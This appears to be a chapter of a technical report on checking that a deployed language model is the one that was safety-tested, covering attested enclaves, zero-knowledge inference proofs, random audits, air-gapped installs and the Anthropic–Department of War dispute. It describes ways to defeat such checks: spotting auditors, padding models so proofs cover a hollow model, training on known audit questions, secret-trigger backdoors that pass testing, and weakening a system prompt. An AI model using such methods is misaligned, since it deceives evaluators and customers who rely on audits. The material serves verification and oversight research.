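An auditor who compares replies has to infer which model produced them, and a provider that recognises the auditor can defeat the comparison. Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs give evidence about the computation. An attested processor signs a record of the code and weights it loaded. A cryptographic proof is a set of numbers that a provider couldn't feasibly produce unless the weights it had committed to generated the reply. The hardware is fast enough to use on every request, but anyone relying on the record has to trust the company that made the hardware. Proofs remove most of the need for that trust but are still far too slow for everyday service.

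### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's operator can't read or change what is inside. Early enclaves held only small programs. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can isolate a whole virtual machine, which leaves room for a language model. An enclave uses remote attestation to show someone elsewhere what it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) says that this person must check that the signature is genuine, the measurement matches a trusted value, and the challenge is fresh.

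Suppose the homework helper's provider runs its model in an enclave. The procedure then goes like this.

1. As the machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the hash into a register: new value = Hash(old value ‖ Hash(software)). The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
2. The software in the enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
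3. The homework company's program sends a random number as a challenge.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the challenge and the enclave's public key with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
5. The company's program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with a published value and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent. Without the challenge, the provider could replay an honest attestation from March.
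6. The program encrypts the pupil's question with the enclave's public key.

After the last step, the provider can no longer route the question to a cheaper machine, because only the attested enclave can decrypt it.

The hash published in step 5 is useful only if somebody has read the source code, built the software and got the same hash. The start-up measurement usually leaves out the weights, which are large and often secret, so the provider loads them later. The measured code then hashes the weights as they arrive and includes the result in a further attestation, so a reader can trust that hash only as much as they trust the code that computed it.

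### From the audit to the reply

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) chains such attestations together so that a test score stays linked to the model once it is deployed. The design is for a developer who won't share the weights and an evaluator who won't reveal the test. Each encrypts its files with the enclave's public key, so neither can read the other's.

In the design's optional first protocol, "prepare", the developer sends the full model to an enclave, which quantises it, hashes both versions and returns the quantised one. The enclave publishes an attestation linking the two hashes.

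In the audit protocol, the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test software and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops a malicious model or test program from tampering with the enclave's records. The enclave releases only the overall score, with an attestation that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

In the inference protocol, a new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from a transparency log and includes them in its own attestation. The provider loads the model. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the attestations. Every reply carries an attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score. The chain for the homework helper might look like this, with invented hashes.

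| Protocol | What the attestation joins | Entry for the homework helper |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Full weights, quantised weights | 18f7 and 2ad4 |
| Audit | Quantised weights, test code and questions, score | 2ad4, 7e19, "refused 970 of 1,000" |
| Inference | Weights in use, prompt, reply, score | 2ad4, the pupil's question, the reply, "refused 970 of 1,000" |

Abraham and Bucknall couldn't find this full binding between a reply and an evaluation at any of the nine providers they studied. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

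Schnabl and colleagues leave protection against replayed attestations out of their published protocols, so an implementer would have to add it. They describe an attestation that binds the model, test and score together, but their audit pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and test and publishes the score separately. An implementer would have to include the score in the signature, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. If the audit and the service start from different software images, a reader also has to check that both use the same engine and sampling settings, because the hash of the weights covers neither.

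### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They ran Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside an enclave and a 16-bit copy on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Dollars per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
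|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | 5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | 2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | 3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit | 202 | 0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

By these figures, a token from the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one from the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The overhead of 21.7 times that Schnabl and colleagues give in their introduction and conclusion compares the ordinary four-core processor with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). They report separately that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as that processor.

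Attestation accounts for little of the slowdown. Nitro Enclaves run on ordinary processors, which are slow at this work with or without an enclave. With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by about 10 per cent. The price doubled mainly because the enclave needed a larger rented machine.

Even at this speed and price, the enclave is practical for a one-off audit. If replies to the 1,000 harmful requests were 200 tokens each, the enclave would take about 30 hours to generate them and cost around $12, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. But at under two tokens a second, it is far too slow to serve the public.

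### Auditing one copy and serving another

The prototype's enclave had too little memory for a large model, so the design includes the prepare protocol. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the quantised copy, serve the full model, and use the attestation linking the two to argue that the audit is "a valid approximation".

That attestation proves where the small copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original model. In the prototype, the 4-bit copy in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit copy on the GPU, though their different context lengths may explain part of the gap. The toxicity rates were close, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent, a difference of one reply in 500. Kadadekar's results show that a model and its quantised copy can differ far more than that in what they refuse. The safe course is therefore to audit the exact copy that will be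 deployed, which requires an enclave large enough to hold it.

### Confidential GPUs

Some GPUs now have enclaves of their own. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) lists NVIDIA's H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 as examples. A confidential virtual machine on the main processor controls the GPU, and the two exchange encrypted data.

Guo and colleagues cite a measured overhead of about 20 per cent on the H100, much smaller than in the Nitro prototype. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a GPU version of their system to need as little as five times the resources of ordinary inference, which now looks pessimistic. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) report an overhead of under 1 per cent for a system on Intel TDX and an H100, but that figure covers only the extra work of producing attestations. The 20 per cent overhead comes from encrypting data moving to and from the GPU.

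Large models need several GPUs. A 140-gigabyte model doesn't fit in the 80 gigabytes of a standard H100, and frontier models are larger. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation of the technology. NVIDIA has designed its newer Blackwell generation to encrypt the links between GPUs as well, which in principle removes this limitation. The 20 per cent figure is for the older H100 and shouldn't be applied to serving a frontier model across many chips.

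Guo and colleagues also object that many providers have built their services on other chips, such as Google's TPUs, and would have to redesign those services. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on three kinds of chip and would need attestation on all three before it could promise that every reply came from an attested machine.

### Services that already use attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known service built this way. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software images for its servers and records their measurements in a transparency log. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it. An Apple employee who wanted to run different software on those servers would first have to log it where researchers could find it.

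Apple built the system for privacy. A phone can confirm that the server runs logged software, but the log doesn't contain safety scores. An evaluator could supply them by signing a statement about a particular log entry, much as one can for a root hash.

Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure comes closer to what an evaluator needs. According to Bicakci, it runs the model in an Intel TDX virtual machine under a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. Anthropic has also published a technical approach to confidential inference.

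### Who can touch the machine

Attestation depends on a secret key inside the processor. Anyone who can extract that key, or trick the processor into signing a false measurement, can forge an attestation for any software. Researchers have shown repeatedly that enclaves can leak secrets to other software on the same machine. They have also demonstrated physical attacks, in which someone with access to the server interferes with its memory to break the enclave's isolation. Some of these attacks allowed them to forge attestations.

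Physical attacks matter here because the provider is the party under suspicion, and it may own the data centre. Duddu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers and rely on memory encryption to stop them, although they cite an attack on memory that gets past such protection. Renting the machine from a cloud company removes it from the model provider's physical control. But in the Nitro prototype, Amazon designed the hardware, signed the attestations and ran the data centre, so a reader would have to trust Amazon in all three roles.

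Manufacturers can fix many flaws with new firmware. The measurement covers the firmware version, so users can protect future replies by refusing machines that still run the old version. But an audit score signed before anyone discovered the flaw becomes doubtful, and the evaluator may have to repeat the test.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A reader who distrusts Intel could then rely on AMD's attestation. But every enclave receives the weights and the test questions, so a flaw in any one enclave could leak both.

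### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted processor. In the usual set-up, as Gong and colleagues describe it, the model's architecture, the prompt, the reply and a commitment to the weights are public, while the weights and all the intermediate values stay secret. The proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and, when used in this architecture, produces this reply to this prompt.

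For example, a model might have two secret weights, w₁ and w₂, which it multiplies by the inputs 3 and 5 before adding the results. The provider publishes the output, 21, and a commitment to the weights. A reader can use the proof to check that the committed weights satisfy 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 21 without learning that they are 2 and 3. For a real model, the proof has to cover billions of such equations.

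Random checks can verify a computation with much less work than it took. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the tables of numbers W and X gives Y. The reader picks a random column of numbers r and compares Yr with W(Xr). For tables with n rows and n columns, this takes on the order of n² multiplications instead of n³, and if the numbers in r come from a large enough range, a wrong Y almost never passes. This version of the check requires access to the weights in W. Proof systems avoid that requirement by applying related checks to committed values, which the reader never sees.

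*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such proofs could link a test result to the model that customers use. The developer commits to a model and proves that it reached a certain score on the auditor's questions. The auditor certifies the commitment, for example by signing it. The developer then sends every customer a proof that the reply came from the certified model. The steps are the same as in Attestable Audits, except that cryptographic proofs replace the processor's signature.

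### The price of a proof

Proof systems perform compute-intensive cryptographic operations for every elementary step of the original computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at 1,000 times or more. Gong and colleagues cite two earlier systems: zkGPT, which takes about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and zkLLM, which takes just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

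*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, September 2026) scales proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only part of the computation. The method divides the model into chunks. The provider runs the model and commits to the values passed from each chunk to the next, a step called sealing, before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks to tie the proof to the prompt and the reply.

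For one run of Llama-2-70B, they sealed 163 chunks and proved five. The whole inference took about 13.9 hours, after a 5.4-hour registration step that a provider does once per model. Nearly all of the 13.9 hours was spent running the model on CPUs in the integer arithmetic that the proof requires. Sealing and proving took 21 minutes, and a reader could check the result in 46 seconds without the weights. The run was limited to eight tokens, prompt and reply combined. At that speed, 1,000 test questions would take about 19 months, and few of them would fit within eight tokens.

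| System | Model | Time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 25 seconds | The whole computation |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | The whole computation |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 21 minutes | All 47 chunks |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 4.6 minutes | 7 of 47 chunks |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 13.9 hours, including the model run | 5 of 163 chunks |

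The times come from different machines, and the TinyLlama rows exclude the time taken to run the model, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Proving time per request also falls when requests share a proof. Lim and Yong proved twelve short TinyLlama requests together in 182 seconds, or about 15 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for one alone. Both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to deploy the protocol, but they describe the protocol's limits in detail.

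### What a sample can miss

If b of the M chunks open to random selection are false and the auditor picks s of them, the chance of missing every false one is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the 70-billion-parameter run, M was 161 and s was 3. A single false chunk would therefore escape 158 times in 161, and the auditor would need 160 independent audits to reach a 95 per cent chance of catching it. For a fine to deter such a provider, it would have to exceed about 54 times what the provider gains by cheating.

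Lim and Yong chose a single false chunk as the worst case. A provider that skips much of the computation to save money produces many false chunks and is easier to catch. Sampling is least likely to catch a provider that does nearly all the work honestly and falsifies one step to change the answer.

When the sample is chosen matters as much as its size. If a formula uses the provider's own sealed data to choose which chunks to check, the provider can falsify a value, see which chunks the formula chooses, and try again until the formula misses the false ones. On GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong propose that an outside party first record the sealed data, then supply the random challenge used to choose the chunks.

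The proof is also for a whole-number conversion of the model, whereas most providers serve a floating-point version on GPUs. For TinyLlama, the two versions had the same most likely next token at about 85 per cent of positions. Lim and Yong did not measure agreement for the 70-billion-parameter model. To rely on these proofs, an evaluator would have to run the safety test on the converted model, and the provider would have to serve it.

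Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time to milliseconds by checking even less. The provider commits to all the activations in a run. The verifier picks a random output value, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this method caught models that behaved very differently from the right one, and several attempts to forge a run failed. The guarantee covers only substantially different models, so a light fine-tune or a good quantised copy might pass. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values to the verifier.

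### Auditing a few thousand requests

Guo and colleagues' system, IMMACULATE, saves money by proving very few requests and avoids whole-number arithmetic by not requiring an exact match. The provider commits to a full-precision reference model but serves an ordinary 16-bit copy. With each reply, it returns a commitment to the scores it used to choose the tokens. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply and its commitment. The provider must then replay the request on the reference model, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and prove how far the two sets of scores differ.

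One measure of that difference is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the reference gives "I" 95 per cent and "Sure" 5 per cent, and the served model gives them 80 and 20, the distance is 0.15. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017 per cent of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7 per cent when it served an 8-bit copy and 11 per cent when it served the 8-billion-parameter model instead.

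A single request is weak evidence. Guo and colleagues set the threshold so high that, by their estimate, an honest reply would fail at most once in 100,000 times. At that setting, a request answered by an 8-bit copy failed between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of the time. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each cheated request has a 1 per cent chance of failing, then about 3,000 audits give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure:

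log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

A large service handles so many requests a day that 3,000 proofs add almost nothing to its costs. Recording and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 1 per cent or less.

Guo and colleagues say the method works without trusted hardware, and the GPUs that serve customers need none. In the prototype, however, an Intel TDX enclave produced the proof, so anyone relying on it still has to trust Intel. The enclave also took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary GPU inference. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave, but it would have to cover a full-precision run of a large model, which would take far more computation.

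The method also can't guarantee any particular reply. It is suited to catching a provider that saves money across many requests, but it could easily miss one that gives worse answers to a few people.

### Proofs of a hollow model

In 2026, two groups showed that a valid proof can cover less than a reader might assume. Neither found an error in the cryptography.

Gong and colleagues built a model that is smaller than it looks. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input: x′ = x + F(x). If the last table of weights inside F contains only zeros, F(x) is zero and the layer changes nothing. A provider can pad a small model with such layers, commit to the padded version and advertise its size. The provider runs only the small model to answer customers and fills in the added layers' values when it produces a proof, so every equation holds. It can also double the model's width by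 storing copies of the same numbers.

In one experiment, a 6-layer model passed as a 12-layer model with twice the width. Its answers and serving time did not change, while a genuine model of the advertised size took 2.4 times as long to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token.

The attack does limited damage for someone who wants to tie a safety evaluation to a deployed model, because the commitment still fixes the weights. If the evaluator tested the padded model and customers get the same padded model, the test result applies. The attack harms customers who pay for a larger model. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper thought there was little motive for the attack, since buyers often judge a model by its answers rather than its parameter count. The attack also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone can compare the commitment with the published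 weights.

None of the fixes that Gong and colleagues discuss is complete. A provider could prove that its weights aren't mostly zeros, but the proof adds overhead, and more sophisticated padding might still pass. Auditors could give the model harder tasks or switch off parts of it to see whether its answers change. An enclave would do more to remove the savings from padding, because attested code would run every layer, even the empty ones.

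### Passing a test by knowing the questions

The other critique is more serious for safety evaluations. Luck and colleagues consider a provider that sees the test questions before it commits to a model. Their example is an insurer that wants to reject claims but must pass an accuracy audit. It trains a model on the audit cases with the correct answers and on many near-copies of those cases marked "reject". The model gets the audit cases right and rejects nearly everything else. In one experiment, a model could pass an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy and get less than 30 per cent right on new cases of the same kind.

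The proof in such an audit is valid, because the committed model did reach that score on those questions. Proving that the training was honest wouldn't help either, because the provider manipulates the data. The provider can even add enough copies of the audit cases for its training data to pass standard statistical tests of similarity.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable only if the auditor used public data, which the schemes' designers allowed. The main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the tests on neural networks were preliminary. But language models can also learn to refuse a known list of requests, so the danger is plausible for them too.

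To fix this, the provider commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh questions, and then proves its score on them. Luck and colleagues prove how closely that score reflects the model's error rate on new questions. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose error rate on n questions is at most t + δ. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nδ²), a model that passes has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ.

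For the homework helper, an error is a harmful request that the model answers, and t is 5 per cent. With 10,000 questions, δ can be 2 points while the chance of a wrong verdict stays below one in 1,000, so a model that passes refuses at least 91 per cent of such requests. With 1,000 questions, the same confidence requires a δ of about 6 points, and the guaranteed refusal rate falls to roughly 83 per cent. The formula is cautious and works for any model, so the true refusal rate will often be higher.

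Attestable Audits provides some of the same protection by encrypting the evaluator's questions before they enter the enclave, so the developer never sees them. This works only if the questions are new, but the prototype used public benchmarks, which any developer could have trained on.

### Prompts and filters

Attested hardware can cover most of the serving stack with little overhead. If the provider puts the system prompt, filters and tool rules inside the enclave, the measured code can hash them along with the weights. Bicakci proposes this for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The signed record for each application covers the model, prompt template, scoring guide, application and output, so a rejected applicant could have an appeal board check that the agency used the declared version.

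Duddu and colleagues extend the record to agents. Before the agent starts, their system lists the tool calls the task should need and the rules that apply. A monitor in the enclave compares every action with this list and blocks any that don't match. A regulator can check the signed record afterwards. Another language model judges whether an action complies with the law, so the record shows that model's decision, which may be wrong.

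Including a filter in the enclave's measurement also makes the filter harder to change quietly. If a provider updates the filter, the measurement changes, and customers' programs will reject the new version until the provider publishes the new value, so everyone can see that something changed. The evaluation result stays attached to the old value, and someone has to decide whether the new filter calls for a new test.

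Zero-knowledge proofs could cover the same parts in principle. The system prompt is part of the model's input, and the provider can keep it secret by publishing only a cryptographic commitment to it. A filter that is itself a neural network needs its own proof, which takes more computation, and so does any program that rewrites the request or the reply. The systems described above prove only the model's computation, so a provider could send a valid proof for a reply from the tested model even after switching off a filter that was running in March.

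| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs | Random audits (IMMACULATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the reader trusts | The chip maker, the measured code and anyone with physical access | The cryptography, its set-up and the translation of the model into equations | The method that produces the proof, and the provider's inability to spot an auditor |
| Cost | About 20 per cent on one H100 | From seconds for GPT-2 to many minutes for 13 billion parameters | At most 1 per cent of throughput, plus a few thousand slow proofs |
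| Which replies it covers | Every reply | Every reply that comes with a proof | The service as a whole |
| Model as served | Yes, in its normal number format | Usually a whole-number conversion | Yes, within a tolerance |
| System prompt | If it is inside the enclave | If the proof includes it | If the proof includes it |
| Filters and tools | If they are inside the enclave | Only with further proofs | No |

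As the entry on set-up shows, some proof systems require trust in more than mathematics, contrary to a common claim. These systems, including the one Lim and Yong use, depend on public parameters that somebody has to generate. Whoever generates the parameters may learn a secret that would let them forge proofs, so a real deployment needs parameters from a ceremony in which many people take part. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally for testing.

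Attested hardware is the only one of these methods that can cover each reply, the prompt and the filters today for a service with many users. Its weak point is physical access, and random audits could partly make up for that if they used proofs that don't depend on the same chip maker. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers, from the customer's side, whether a provider serves the model it sold. For now, the homework company therefore has to ask for attestation in its contract.

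## Models served on air-gapped networks

On an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network, the customer usually holds the model files and can hash them, whereas a provider that runs a model on its own machines has to prove what it loaded. The vendor can't point an alias at a new snapshot or swap in a quantised copy, so the customer can keep running the tested version for years. But outside evaluators can't query the model, and the vendor can't monitor it for misuse. The customer also can't consult an online transparency log or learn promptly that someone has stolen a signing key.

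Suppose a prison wants the homework helper for inmates studying for exams who may not use the internet. The company offers to install its open-weight version on a server inside the prison.

### Carrying the model in

The work starts on a connected machine at the company's office.

1. The company downloads the model and checks the developer's signature, the proof that the signature is in the public log, and the current list of withdrawn keys.
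2. It adds everything else the server will run, including the engine, drivers, filter and system prompt, and converts the weights to the number format that the prison's hardware needs.
3. It runs the 1,000 harmful requests on this exact package, on the same kind of hardware, and saves the replies and the score.
4. It lists the hash of every file in a manifest, signs the manifest and copies everything to a disk. It sends the root hash to the prison separately, for example by letter.
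5. Prison staff load the disk on a checking machine that has no link to the server. They scan it for malware, verify the signature with a public key they received earlier, and compare the root hash with the one in the letter.
6. They install the package, hash the files again on the server and run the 1,000 requests there.
7. If the score is close to the expected one, two members of staff sign a dated acceptance record. From then on, the server hashes the files every time it loads the model.

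The letter protects against someone replacing the whole disk, including the hash. The disk must contain everything a connected machine would look up online.

| What travels with the weights | What the prison can check with it |
|---|---|
| Manifest with the company's signature | That all the files belong to one release and nobody has altered them |
| Developer's signature, certificate and log proof | That the original weights came from the developer |
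| Record of the conversion | Which original weights the converted copy came from |
| Bill of materials | Whether a newly announced flaw affects the server |
| Evaluator's signed statement | Which root hash the published 97 per cent refers to |
| Test questions, scoring code, saved replies and expected score | Whether the installed system behaves like the tested one |
| Trusted public keys, timestamps and a dated revocation list | Whether each signature was valid when the signer made it |

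The saved replies include the harmful answers that the model gave in testing, so the prison should keep them encrypted and off the server that inmates use.

A later patch goes through the same steps. The disk only needs to carry the changed files, but the company has to sign a complete new manifest so that staff can't mix files from different releases. The manifest also needs a release number, and the server should reject any release with a lower number than its current one. Without this check, the server could accept an old release that the developer has withdrawn, because the signature is still valid and an isolated server can't check for withdrawals online.

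The procedure is slow. If the prison accepts one delivery a month, a jailbreak published the day after a delivery will work there for about a month, though only people inside can use it.

### What fails after the delivery

If the company's certificate expires next March, a strict checking tool will reject the package after that date even if the files haven't changed, and staff may be tempted to switch off the check or set the clock back. An independent timestamp solves this, as it does for Sigstore's short-lived certificates. The prison also needs Sigstore's public keys on the disk, and the new ones whenever Sigstore replaces them.

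Stolen keys are more dangerous. If a thief takes the company's signing key, the company can withdraw it the same day, but the prison's server would still accept a fake patch signed with that key because its revocation list dates from the last delivery. The prison can reject any delivery whose revocation list is more than 30 days old, so the thief could use the key only until the last genuine list passes that limit. Comparing the root hash with a letter also helps, because the thief would have to forge the letter too.

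A server with too little memory for a 140-gigabyte model may need a 4-bit copy. The company can test the version the prison will use if it makes that copy before the transfer. If a technician makes it inside the prison instead, the new file has a hash that nobody outside has seen, and the March result covers only the original. The technician would have to run the 1,000 requests again, because some of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies refused far fewer harmful requests than their originals. Rounding the weights in memory at start-up is easier to overlook, since the file on disk still matches the manifest.

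Isolation prevents the vendor from silently updating a model, but the operator can still change it. An administrator tired of refusals can add "always answer the question" to the system prompt, and nobody outside will know. The server can refuse to start when the prompt's hash differs from the manifest, but an administrator with full control can disable that check. Requiring two people to approve each change makes this harder. The operator could also send an inspector the root hash of its configuration and change log every month, which the inspector could check against the server and the log on a later visit.

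Some products filter requests by sending each one to an online moderation service, which an air-gapped server can't reach. If the software treats a missing answer as approval, the filter stops working even though no one changed it. Running the 1,000 requests on the server would probably reveal this.

### Who can change Claude on military systems

One of the most detailed public accounts of a commercial model on closed government systems comes from a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Both cases raised the question of who can change a model after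 the Department installs it.

The Department uses Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic says it can influence a model only before the Department deploys it. Anthropic says it can't access, alter or shut down the model once it is in a secure government environment, and that there is "no back door or remote kill switch". The Department had pointed out that cleared Anthropic engineers might work on its systems. Anthropic replied that these engineers could get access only from the Department and would work under its oversight.

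These systems may not all be air-gapped, since some of the approvals Anthropic cites are for cloud systems that handle unclassified data. But a vendor would make the same claim about access to an air-gapped network.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a deployed model is updated. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the Department test each new model before the Department approves it. They use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, and it can't see the Department's prompts. This account comes from declarations by Anthropic's staff, but the government offered no evidence against it.

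The government's case changed as the litigation went on. A memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A declaration on 17 March repeated the warning about interference during operations, but another a week later discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

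A frozen model's weights don't change with new data, so the warning about drift was wrong for such a model. Its answers can still change if the Department changes its own prompts or documents.

Poisoning is technically possible. A poisoned model would carry Anthropic's genuine signature, so the Department would have to find the fault by testing, and tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random requests will miss the fault about nine times in ten. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret trigger phrase could pass far larger tests. But every supplier's models carry this risk, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

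### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding among other things that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. Judge Rita Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models as undisputed. She noted that the Department controls when to deploy future versions and had introduced no evidence that its tests would miss a planted vulnerability. The lack of such evidence doesn't establish that the tests are reliable. She also wrote that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The statute requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of either.

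The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had argued that it made little difference whether the court considered the current model or its successor. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes him as saying "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today".

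Katsas's majority opinion was based on what Anthropic does before delivery. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in this case covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinion as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

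Both decisions are consistent with Anthropic being unable to change the installed copy but deciding how the next one will behave. They also make an evaluation result harder to interpret, because a trained refusal that raises a model's score on a safety test may look like a defect to a military customer.

The National Law Review analysis warns that the government could now treat a supplier's ability to push software updates as a supply chain risk. A supplier could address that concern by delivering fixed versions that the customer tests and approves, but this would not remove refusals trained into the weights.

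Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

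### Gemini on isolated hardware

Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on hardware in the customer's building. The air-gapped form needs no connection to Google or the internet. Google made Gemini generally available on it in August 2025.

The main difference from the prison's server is that Gemini's weights are secret. Google relies on confidential computing in NVIDIA's chips, which can protect the customer's prompts from Google and Google's weights from the customer. A customer who can't read the weights can't hash them directly, and would have to rely on Google's version label or on a hash signed by attested hardware. To connect a published Gemini evaluation to the customer's on-site copy, the evaluation report would need to include the same hash.

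### What the public can find out

When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. It doesn't appear to have published separate results for them.

Evaluation results for the commercial models are a poor substitute for results from the air-gapped ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues express deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), and all three inputs differ between the two deployments. The weights (M) differ because Anthropic says it trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that standard models may refuse to work with.

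The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes differences between commercial Claude and Claude Gov in the surrounding software (S) and the context (C). Commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't change what the model does, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov's context includes offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, both of which the government usage policy permitted as of January 2026. The policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

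In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial Claude model instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. A refusal rate measured on either model would have been a bad guide to the other.

The public knows this mainly because of the lawsuits. The court's description of the Department's tests includes no scores, snapshot names or hashes, so an outsider can't tell which model the Department tested or how well that model performed.

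The Department could disclose more without revealing the model or its uses. On the day it deployed a new version, it could publish a cryptographic commitment to the hash of the files and name the public safety evaluations that its testers had repeated. Outsiders couldn't verify the statement, but an inspector with the right clearance could later open the commitment, hash the installed files and check whether the Department was still running the version it had tested.

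## Re-running a safety evaluation on the deployed model

Anyone with an account can send test questions to a public API, so the simplest check on a published score is to run the test again. If the new score is different, the model may have changed, or the developer may have tested a version that the public can't use. The difference may also come from chance or a different scorer.

### Which version the developer tested

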